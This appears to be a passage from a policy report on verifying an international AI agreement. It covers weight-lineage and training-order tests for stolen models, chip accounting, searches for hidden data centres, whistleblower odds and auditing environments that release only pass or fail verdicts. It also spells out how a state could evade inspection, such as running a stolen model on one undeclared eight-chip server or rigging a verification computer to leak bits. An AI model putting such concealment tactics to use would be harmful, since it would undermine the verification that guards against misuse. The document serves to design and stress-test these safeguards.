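A can trust a positive result from this test whatever B has done to its model, because the guarantee against false alarms depends only on how A's firm trained M. A negative result means less, since B could rearrange the neurons without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test, based on two sets of internal values that any such rearrangement should move together. This test also separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, and it still worked after the team replaced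 one of a model's 32 main blocks and retrained that block from scratch, whichever block they chose. It also traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B back to the larger model that Meta had cut down to make it, so it can work after at least that form of compression. Storing each weight in fewer bits would probably affect the test less, because rounding barely changes a neuron's weights.

The method has confirmed the origin of one real leak. In 2024 a model called Miqu-70B appeared online, and users argued about whether it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the question by acknowledging that it did and that the company had built it on Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later compared the weights and found an unmistakable match with Llama 2, but no match between Llama 2 and two other models of the same size. Such an admission is unlikely in a dispute between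 states, so verifiers would have to rely more on the test.

A match would not prove theft. Mistral could have started from Llama 2 because Meta had published it. If A's firm and a laboratory in B had both built on the same published model, their models would match too, so inspectors should first compare both with published models. A match also doesn't show who copied whom. B could accuse A's firm of stealing M from B, and inspectors would need the dates of the two commitments, or a genuine training record, to settle the dispute.

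Newer methods are meant to reduce the work of such comparisons or widen their scope. *modelDNA* (2026) uses a sample of the weights and is designed to identify the parents of merged models. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares how widely certain weights vary from layer to layer, a pattern expected to persist through continued training. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses the distances among many models at once, which could help if A did not know which of its models B had copied.

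### Comparing behaviour

Inspectors who can't see the weights can compare the models' outputs. Similar answers are weak evidence of a shared origin, however, because separately trained models often learn from much the same text. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses unrelated models as a control group, testing whether a model agrees with its alleged parent more than they do. *Stemma* (2026) reduces each answer to one of a limited set of decisions, since exact wording changes with the prompt and with fine-tuning, and reports separating related from unrelated models more clearly than earlier methods. *TokenPrint* (2026) needs only 250 passes through each model and is meant to identify cases for closer testing.

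*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) found much stronger evidence of a model's origin in the order of its training data. Developers normally shuffle their data at random. Because a model retains text from later in training slightly better, it carries a faint trace of that order, which a separately trained model would share only by chance. The tester measures how well the suspect model predicts thousands of passages from the alleged parent's training data, and checks whether it does better on the passages that came later in the parent's training.

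They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was about 10^-8 or less in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, the fine-tuning that obscured the model's origin also made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. The trace was still detectable in a model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, with a p-value below 10^-4, although the test needed 256 million tokens of queries.

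The same test exposed a false training history. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a deduplicated dataset, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found evidence that it was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10^-60). This was presumably a labelling mistake, but it had gone unnoticed in a model that many researchers use to study training.

To use the test on B's ninth model, A's firm would need its own record of M's training order. It should file a hash of that order in advance. Otherwise, B could object that the firm chose an order to fit the result.

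### Marks planted by the owner

A's firm could also prepare for theft by planting a mark in M. It might train M to repeat a secret random string, to respond in a particular way to a secret trigger, or to leave a statistical pattern in its text. If the firm had already deposited a hash of a long random string and B's model then produced that string, B would have almost no innocent explanation.

But the firm has to add a mark before the model is stolen, so marks can't help with models that are already finished. Marks can also disappear. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks a model has learned to put in its text. And once the firm reveals a mark to prove its case, other thieves know what to remove. The trace left by the order of the training data requires only that the firm keep its records, and it remains useful after everybody knows about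 it. Marks therefore work best alongside the other tests.

### Distilled models

B could train a new model from random initial weights on M's answers. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a distilled model as independent because it inherits no weights from M, so comparing weights would not link the two. A behavioural method such as *TokenPrint*, which does not depend on shared weights, might detect a resemblance, but that resemblance would be hard to distinguish from the one between any two good models.

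A training record would pass too, since B really did the training and the record would be false only about where the data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a party to trace a random sample of its data to a public dataset, an outside supplier or the program that generated it. If B said that Model 3 had written some of the text, inspectors could rerun Model 3 to check.

B could hide fine-tuning on M's answers much more easily than training a model entirely on them, because fine-tuning needs far less text. Eight chips running M could generate 10 billion tokens in about 72 days, assuming two operations per parameter for each token and the efficiency used earlier for training. That might be enough to improve a model B had already trained. Generating the 10 trillion tokens that Model 3 was trained on would take the same chips almost 200 years.

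### Comparing two secret models

The weight comparison requires both models to be in one place, but neither A's firm nor B will show its model to the other. They could use an auditing environment to make the comparison as follows.

1. Each side lodges a hash of its model and agrees on the comparison software.
2. Each side brings its model in encrypted form. The environment decrypts the files and checks them against the hashes.
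3. It feeds the same public text to each model in turn and keeps the internal values.
4. It pairs up the neurons, calculates the result and releases a single word, "related" or "unrelated", according to a threshold fixed in advance.
5. Both sides watch it erase everything else.

The tougher test's error rate is not yet known well enough for this job. Zhu and colleagues had 141 unrelated pairs of models, and even a test that raised no false alarms on that many pairs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. If A compared 100 of its models with B's nine, that rate would produce about 19 false alarms in 900 comparisons. A positive result should therefore lead to further tests before anyone makes an accusation.

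The harder problem is finding a computing environment that protects both sides' secrets. Baker and colleagues describe one in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers while the other side controls what leaves the building. That protects one party's secrets, but here both parties have them, and A's firm would have to bring M, the model it most wants to protect, into a building that B helps to guard. Protected processors are an alternative because they let each side release its data only to a program it has approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Rival states would have more reason to attack the hardware, and researchers have already broken the security of some of these processors.

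Cryptography might make the shared building unnecessary. Liang and colleagues' method can prove how well a committed model predicts texts chosen by somebody else, which is the information the training-order test needs. A's firm could send B passages from M's training data, keep their training order secret, and look for a trace of that order in B's proven results. Proving the results for 5 million tokens, the number Kuditipudi and colleagues used for some of their models, would take about 15 days on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters. If the computation grew in proportion to model size, a model as big as M would need 100 GPUs for about 11 days. Nobody has yet demonstrated the two methods together, and A's firm would have to reveal some of its training data.

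### Why the inventory still needs training records

If A offers M for comparison, a lineage test can show that B's ninth model derives from M. The test can't rule out that B took the model from a third state that hasn't offered its models for comparison, or distilled it from someone else's model. Only a training record gives positive evidence that B made the model, so an inventory meant to replace training-run verification still depends on it.

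A training record is much more convincing if B committed to its data before training started and inspectors accounted for its chips during training, so the inventory still depends partly on training-run verification. The inventory narrows that task, because B needs a full record only for models it wants to run at scale and can leave out its failed experiments. Unlike monitoring known chips, it also limits the use of models trained at hidden sites, because B would have no acceptable record for such a model and could not openly run it in its declared data centres.

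### Models older than the agreement

Honest parties will have trouble following this rule at first. B trained Model 3 before anyone asked it to calculate a seed from its data, and it can't do so retroactively. The proposed zero-knowledge proofs also require commitments made before training. If B kept its checkpoints and the order of its data, inspectors could still rerun segments and test how much of the data the model memorized, as Choi and colleagues did with Pythia, whose developers had not followed their scheme. These checks would show that the record is faithful, but not that it is unique. For some older models, the checkpoints or data may no longer exist.

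The practical answer is probably to set a cut-off date on which both sides submit hashes of all their existing models. Those models could run with whatever records their owners have, while later models would need a full record. B could not submit spare hashes and assign one to M afterwards, because a hash is computed from a file's exact contents. Without the cut-off, a ban on every model lacking a full record would make both sides switch off most of what they run, so neither would sign. Exempting older models on request would let B claim that M was old.

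This protects M only if B steals it after the cut-off. A model stolen earlier would enter the list with the rest, and A would have to rely on lineage tests to find it. This weakness should matter less as older models fall behind newer ones, and the agreement could speed this up by letting exemptions expire after, say, two years.

B might then try to keep the exemption by claiming that M is a further-trained version of one of its older models. Inspectors could check this without A's help by comparing the weights of the two models, both already in B's inventory. They would find no relationship between them.

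## Searching for models and chips that nobody declared

State B's remaining option is to leave M off the inventory and run it on a computer that no inspector knows about. Finding such hidden sites is subgoal 2.B in Baker and colleagues' framework, and it is the task where inspectors get the least help from B. They can check Model 3 by asking for the file, the records and the chips, but B gives them nothing to examine when they try to show that it has no ninth model.

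How reassuring it is when a search finds nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a model that was there. Suppose State A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is running M in secret. If inspectors find nothing in a search that would detect M 95 per cent of the time, A should lower its estimate to about 1 per cent. If the search would detect M only 20 per cent of the time, A should lower its estimate only to about 17 per cent.

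### Why inspectors look for chips

Baker and colleagues compared the resources that go into AI and chose chips as the easiest to count, but they did not list finished weights as a separate resource. Weights are even more specialised than chips, since a file like M is useful only for running M, but they are as easy to store as any other data.

A state or company could keep copies of an undeclared model on drives in a desk drawer, and inspectors who found one might not recognise it. If the file were encrypted, it would look like random data, and its hash would not match any on a list of known models. Searching every drive in the country would also mean opening the files of hospitals, banks and ministries, which governments would probably refuse to allow.

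But B can't use M without decrypting it and loading it into the memory of suitable chips. Those chips take up space, draw power and come from a handful of factories, so a practical search has to look for the chips.

### How little hardware M needs

M fits in one standard server with eight of B's chips, which have 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. M takes up 1,000 gigabytes, leaving only 128 for the software and the model's working memory of each conversation. If M were compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fit on four chips.

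The number of chips grows with the amount of work. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and two operations per parameter for each token, one chip can produce about 200 of M's tokens per second. That gives these rough figures:

| Use of M | Chips |
|---|---|
| One compressed copy | 4 |
| One full copy, running up to 32 AI agents at 50 tokens per second each | 8 |
| A public service with 10 million users a day, at 10,000 tokens each | about 5,800 |
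| A million agents working non-stop at 50 tokens per second each | 250,000 |

A real service would probably need more, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training and demand has peaks. If M used only some of its parameters for each token, it would need less computing but just as much memory.

Developing a leading model takes far more hardware. Baker and colleagues estimated that this took close to hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and that the number was rising. Even 100,000 chips would be 12,500 times as many as M needs.

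M is also far below the scale that most of Baker and colleagues' checks are meant to cover. Eight chips would take about 42 years to do as much computing as 2,000 chips do in two months. Power meters and other physical sensors have margins of error wide enough to hide M. Whistleblowers and interviews may not reveal it either, because so few people need to know about it.

How serious this gap is depends on what B wants to use M for. A public service or a large automated research programme would need thousands of chips, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing them. But a few dozen agents looking for flaws in a rival's software would need only one server. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether a leading model has to run at scale to be dangerous.

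### Where a draft agreement sets the limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one of the strictest chip limits so far. It would move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, a version of the same definitions, gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example of a group over the limit. Two such servers, with 16 chips, would be just within it.

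The limit of 16 H100s is based on how long training would take. Running non-stop, that many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft starts to require monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, where it bans training. Very few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a site with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

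MIRI tightened the definition in April 2026. The draft had measured chips only by speed, as had every earlier reporting threshold, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That paper gives the example of 50 older A100 chips, which are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory. Large memories make it easier to train one model across many small sites, so the new definition also covers any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and somebody would probably reveal the operation.

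The change also helps against M, but not enough. Under the old definition, B could have kept two of its eight-chip servers together without registering them, and run two copies of M. Under the new definition it could keep only one server, because two have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, which is over the limit, while one has 1,128. B could still run M on that server without breaking the rules on chips, and its only offence would be leaving M off the inventory. MIRI's argument that somebody would talk is also much weaker for one server than for tens of thousands of sites.

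Negotiators could lower the memory limit to 1,000 gigabytes, or to 500 to cover a compressed copy. But a single server with eight ordinary H100s has 640 gigabytes, so a limit of 500 would require many small research groups to register their sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the existing 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that lowering the limit makes chips harder to track and the tracking more intrusive.

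Scher and colleagues say the draft is meant to stop dangerous models from being trained, and that once such a model exists, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. An agreement based on model inventories faces that problem from the start.

### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to register. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, only ASML makes the machines that print them, and three firms supply the fast memory. Inspectors at those plants could record each chip and follow it to a data centre. A verifier would then carry out what Baker and colleagues call chain-of-custody checks, confirming the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture until destruction.

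Random sampling is good at finding large gaps. If 5,000 of B's 50,000 registered chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 29 registered chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only eight were missing, they would have to ask for about 15,600 to have the same chance. Counting every chip would then be simpler, and it is feasible when all of them are supposed to be in 6,250 servers at three sites.

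B might say that the missing chips had broken and been scrapped. At one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the rate used in the design for network taps, B would have about 8,760 failures a year. If just 1 per cent of them led to a scrapped chip, B could account for 88 missing chips a year, enough for 11 copies of M. The MIRI draft therefore puts the destruction of chips under international oversight. It also suggests that governments buy broken chips so that nobody can repair them and use them elsewhere.

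Chips sold before the register began are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, far more than the eight that M needs. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone do not reliably show where chips end up.

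Governments have other ways to find chips that their own citizens are hiding. They can require owners to report them, pay people to hand them in, monitor the repair trade or set up fake sales. Firmware updates could make the chips report their location, though an owner can decline to install them. Scher and colleagues distinguish this domestic search from the harder international problem, in which the government itself may be hiding chips. For example, B's police could be very good at catching smugglers but never search a building that belongs to B's intelligence service.

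B could also rent chips abroad. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Governments could make them check customers' identities as well. But a customer can split its work among several companies, and an order for eight chips would not look unusual. Inspectors checking the host country's data centres might still find M there, but they would have the right to look only if that country had joined the agreement.

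A more ambitious idea is to make hidden chips useless even if nobody finds them. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence, which the verifier would issue only for hardware it could monitor. This would work as well on eight chips as on 80,000, but B would be giving a rival the power to shut down its AI industry. As a compromise, a few designated chips belonging to B could issue the licences while the verifier monitored their communications, so that A could see every licence but not refuse any.

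Existing chips are not secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing them is a long-term solution and offers little protection against a thief who has a server today.

### Heat, power and satellite images

A large data centre is hard to disguise because its chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the visible signs change with size:

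- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It needs a large array of cooling towers or chillers, which looks odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.
- A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, a type found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

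A program for spotting data centres in satellite images showed the same pattern. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected if a state tried to conceal it.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could plausibly look into all of them. Inspectors would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, which draw steady power at that level. A site that draws only 100 kilowatts is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

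Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment consume about 130 megawatts. At that rate, M's server would need about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. They also note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a determined state might be able to power even a very large site without using the public grid.

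Power use also does not show what the chips are doing, and Ansari notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training this way.

These methods would not help anyone find a single server, but they are still worth having because they would make it risky for B to build a secret site large enough to train M's successor or to offer M to millions of people.

### What inspectors can do on the spot

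Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre from its racks, cables and noise once they are inside, but it is harder to know which building to visit. The MIRI draft sets a schedule by site size: sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, more than 100 by day 100, and the rest above the 16-chip limit within two years. It sets no date for smaller sites.

The draft also lets a party request a "challenge inspection", a visit at short notice to a place it suspects. This would be valuable if A had a tip. But according to MIRI's summary, a council made up at first of the US and China must approve these inspections unanimously, so a member could block a visit to its own sites unless the final text made an exception.

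The hidden chips could also be inside a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues treat this separately from the case of a hidden building, and suggest a method that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses at nuclear plants. IAEA inspectors compare a facility with its plans, ideally during construction, to check for secret rooms. This would be particularly useful in State B, since an extra 10 kilowatts would be too small to notice in the power use of a site with thousands of chips. Cameras could watch for anyone carrying chips in or out.

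Scher and colleagues rated how useful each method would be for checking another country, at different site sizes. A dash means they did not mark the method as useful.

| Method | 10,000 chips | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Monitoring the black market | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
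| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
| Monitoring electricity | Very | – | – | – |

The ratings are the drafters' judgements, not test results. The drafters also rated the case of a single chip, and marked no method as useful for finding it. M's eight chips fall between that case and the last column, where the search would depend mainly on paperwork and people.

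### People who know

Anyone who knows about an undeclared model can reveal it, however small the server it runs on. Baker and colleagues divide the methods that rely on people into whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues suggest a whistleblower programme that lets employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a false statement. Employees would also meet the verifier regularly in person. If everybody attends these meetings, attendance does not identify a whistleblower. The programme could offer anonymous reporting and cash rewards, and limit questions to possible breaches so that staff do not reveal trade secrets.

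Its strength depends on how many people share the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

P(at least one report) = 1 − 0.99^k

With k = 287 people, the chance of a report within a year is 94 per cent. With ten people, it is under 10 per cent within a year and about 39 per cent within five. The 1 per cent yearly chance that any one person reports is invented, and it is probably too high for ten people whom B's security service has picked for their loyalty. If B used M more widely, more people would know about it, including the analysts who read its answers and the officials who asked for them.

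Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful even for a 16-chip site, while Baker and colleagues doubt that any method based on people would be reliable for small deployments. They differ partly because Scher and colleagues imagine a world so worried about AI that it has agreed to stop developing it. An engineer in that world might see reporting a secret project as a duty to humanity. Under a more modest agreement to list models, B's engineers might see M as a national asset, so Baker and colleagues' doubts seem more realistic.

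People can reveal a secret by accident in interviews, because a group that has agreed on a false story has to keep its details consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, since governments could abuse them. Interviewers also need to know whom to ask. B could let them question every engineer at its three declared sites without revealing M, because none of those engineers had heard of it.

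Intelligence agencies can work without B's cooperation. They could recruit an official, intercept messages or break into B's networks. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. Countries with weaker agencies might have to trust the US and China to watch each other closely. Evidence from spies is also awkward to use, because showing it can expose the source.

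These agencies can start with public information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA database that collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar one for AI fairly quickly, and include patents and shipping records for chips. It might show that a laboratory in B had bought cooling equipment it had no obvious use for.

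M's effects might also attract attention, for example if B's hackers suddenly became much better. But Baker and colleagues caution that such signs may appear only after the harm is done, and that outsiders would struggle to tell whether an undeclared model, a permitted one or ordinary human work caused them.

AI could make these searches harder, because as AI systems take over engineering work, fewer people will need to know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do this work to report violations. Someone in B could remove that training, but that person would then be another potential witness.

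### Two declared stockpiles

Arms inspectors have faced incomplete lists before. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. That year it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs. The IAEA had to decide whether the list covered all the highly enriched uranium South Africa had made.

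The IAEA does such checks by striking a balance. Krawec explains that a facility submits an itemised list giving the type, form, quantity and location of its material, and that the agency compares this with its own measurements and with earlier reports. In simple form:

unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors can apply the same idea at an enrichment plant to uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that bombs need. Enrichment concentrates these atoms in the product but creates none. Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If its waste was 0.30 per cent uranium-235, the plant should have produced about 458 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. A state that declared only 400 kilograms would have to account for the other 58, about enough for one simple bomb.

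The balance can be no more accurate than the measurements behind it. If the waste actually contained 0.35 per cent, 400 kilograms would be nearly right. In South Africa, the first calculations also showed apparent discrepancies. Inspectors worked through years of the plant's operating records and eventually found that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The government wanted the inspectors to succeed and let them visit sites that were not on its list. Even so, the IAEA did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

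Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. The declaration covered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and set up a team in 2014 to resolve them. Syria amended it many times over the following decade. In 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible.

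At the end of 2024, when Bashar al-Assad's government fell, 19 issues were still open. The new government invited the inspectors back, and the OPCW has since said that more than 100 other sites may have been involved.

In principle, inspectors could calculate a balance for chemicals as they can for uranium, but the government gave them few original records. It claimed to have used up or destroyed some material before they arrived, and it had strong reasons to mislead them. The inspectors could watch the listed material being destroyed, but they had no reliable total to compare it with.

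### Why files do not balance

If B stole 25 kilograms of enriched uranium from A, somebody could discover the loss by weighing A's stock. When B copies M, A's firm still has the original, so its accounts correctly show one model at the start of the year, none added or removed, and one at the end. B's false accounts omit the copy and show eight models at the start, none added or removed, and eight at the end. Both sets of accounts balance, so checking the totals would not reveal the copy.

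Good production records would not solve this. In South Africa, such records showed the maximum amount of uranium that could exist. A training record shows that a state or company made a model, but not how many copies could exist or who has them. The closest substitute would be a complete log, kept by A's firm, of everything that ever left A's servers, but inspectors in B could not reconstruct it.

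Inspectors can account for chips by tracking additions and removals, because nobody can copy a chip. Krawec proposes a hardware version of the IAEA's list, in which data centres would confidentially report their chips, memory, storage and cooling equipment, but rates it as hard to introduce soon because it needs an international body with the power to demand the reports. With such a list, inspectors could treat B's chips much as the IAEA treats uranium. If B started the year with 44,000 chips, scrapped 2,000 and ended with 50,000, it should have acquired 8,000. If the manufacturers' records showed 8,500 delivered, 500 would be missing.

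Nuclear inspectors can tolerate a small error because a bomb needs a known minimum of material, and they try to keep the uncertainty below that amount. Inspectors looking for a training run that needs 10,000 chips could likewise tolerate 500 missing chips. But a copy of M runs on eight chips, so the missing 500 could run 62 copies, and the balance would have to be right to within eight chips in 50,000.

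The difference between material and files would also matter if B later decided to give up M. South Africa could prove that it had given up its bombs because the uranium from them still existed, and inspectors could weigh it. If B confessed and deleted M, it could show inspectors an empty drive, but they would have no way to know whether other copies remained.

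## Resolving mismatches without exposing secrets

Rerunning Model 3 requires loading it, and State B will question why State A's inspectors should have any access to the file. An inspection system that let a rival read all eight of B's models would make them easy to steal. State A has the same worry, since the rules would bind both countries and A's firm would have to submit M to checks by B.

Inspectors only need the answer to a question about the file, though, and that answer can be a single bit, pass or fail. If B's data centre released nothing but 10,000 such bits a month, Model 3's 100 gigabytes would take more than 6 million years to leak out. Smaller secrets are harder to protect. From one rigged verdict, A could learn whether the name of a certain submarine appears in a prompt from B's navy. B therefore needs to know that each verdict reveals only the answer to the agreed question,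 and A needs to know that B hasn't rigged the equipment to pass everything.

### Three computers that have to agree

Cankaya would put a small auditing environment inside each monitored data centre, so that B's secrets never leave the building. It would contain at least three computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, with different suppliers and different software. A check on one of Model 3's answers would go like this:

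1. A sends in the hashes of the records it wants to check, along an optical fibre that carries light in one direction only. The sending end has a laser but no detector, the receiving end has a detector but no laser, and B watches the fibre for anything coming back.
2. B supplies the matching records, its log entries and Model 3's weights. Splitters give all three computers identical copies.
3. Each computer checks the records against the hashes, reruns Model 3 and compares the result with the recorded answer.
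4. If all three verdicts agree, the verdict comes out. If they differ, nothing does.
5. B's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which it sends in batches or at random times. This removes any message hidden in the light itself or in its timing. A's computer gets a copy, so A can confirm that B did not alter the verdict on the way out.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to vet completely. Cankaya proposes that each side's simple, trusted computer send the heavy calculation to a fast, untrusted one without including the answer B recorded, so that a tampered chip can't just send back the expected answer.

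Release requires all three computers to match, so the third party's computer cannot override the other two. It would still help after a mismatch, because investigators would start with whichever computer differed from the others.

A rigged computer can also disagree on purpose, and each verdict it blocks leaks information to its owner. Cankaya counts this as one bit per blocked verdict, but it could be more, because choosing which of 10,000 checks to spoil conveys about 13 bits. Releasing verdicts in batches would reduce the leak, and Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults, above which the parties investigate. He considers even a few leaked bits potentially serious. But the whole environment might fill only three server racks, so the two sides could guard it much more closely than they could a data centre.

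### What warhead inspection taught

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem first. They may want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but a full radiation reading would reveal how the warhead works. Researchers therefore built "information barriers", which take the reading, analyse it in isolation and display only a pass or fail result. Cankaya describes two of these systems, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET ran jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS used custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

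The warhead's owner fears that the device will leak the design, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged the result. Cankaya reports that after three decades, researchers had built mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". In one experiment, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

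Cankaya concludes that rivals should stop trying to build one computer they both trust. The only shared parts in his design are optical, such as splitters, and either side can examine them under a microscope or send them to a laboratory.

### A jointly run data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme with more shared equipment. Single-purpose devices on B's network would produce commitments to the traffic, much as Cankaya's taps do. These devices don't need to be fast, so an older chip factory could make them while both sides watched. B would submit its records to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. A would supply its own tests, which could stay secret so that B couldn't prepare for them, and both sides would see the results.

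The parties would then have one site to guard instead of one in each data centre. But B's weights would have to leave its buildings, and both sides would have to rely on computers they had inspected together, which experience with warheads suggests is difficult. Cankaya's version looks better for routine checks on B. A neutral site would suit a comparison between M and B's ninth model, where both sides have a secret to protect.

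Harack and colleagues also describe a version that uses the protected mode of existing AI chips, and suggest running the two in parallel. They think designing and installing the network devices might take as little as several months. Even so, they judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort.

Little of either scheme exists as hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated exact recomputation in software. TrustGuard, an academic prototype, is the closest precedent he found for holding back a result until another device has checked it. In TrustGuard, a small "sentry" repeats a processor's arithmetic before releasing any output. The sentry needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, perhaps few enough for engineers to prove it correct. However, TrustGuard depends on a single sentry that everybody trusts. Cankaya lists the installation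 and power supply of the rival computers as unsolved security problems.

### When a check fails

If B cannot produce the content behind a hash, it fails the check. If the three computers disagree, the parties examine the computers. The result is harder to interpret when all three show that Model 3 did not produce the recorded answer. B may have used M, but an engineer may also have forgotten to log a software update, or a chip may have made an error. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If A treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but accepting every excuse would let B cheat with little risk.

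Suppose inspectors make 10,000 checks a month and one check in 10,000 fails for an innocent reason. They will see one false alarm a month on average. If M wrote some share of the recorded answers, its mismatches would come on top:

average mismatches = checks × (innocent rate + M's share)

Inspectors can look into every mismatch if there are only one or two a month. They could involve the two governments when there are five in a month, which would happen to an honest B about once in 23 years. If M wrote 0.1 per cent of the answers, B would average 11 mismatches a month and reach five in 98 per cent of months. If M's share were only 0.016 per cent, in line with its eight chips, B would average 2.6 and reach five in only 12 per cent of months. Inspectors should therefore keep a yearly total as well. An honest B would average 12 mismatches a year, and a B using M at the lower rate would average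 31. With a yearly limit of 23, inspectors would catch that use of M about 95 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse an honest B in about one year out of 300.

Inspectors can learn more from a single mismatch by sampling around it. Say they check another 1,000 records from the same server in the same week. After a one-off error, there is a 90 per cent chance that all of them match. If M wrote 1 per cent of that server's answers, inspectors would expect about ten more failures. Different causes should leave different patterns:

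| Cause | When inspectors rerun the record | Other records from the same server |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch in the auditing environment | It passes | They pass |
| One-off error on B's chip | It fails again | They pass |
| Defective chip | It fails again | Failures continue until B replaces the chip |
| Unlogged software update | It passes once B corrects the log | Almost all fail after a certain date, then pass with the corrected log |
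| M wrote the answer | It fails under any settings B names | Some fail, and the text is unlike Model 3's |

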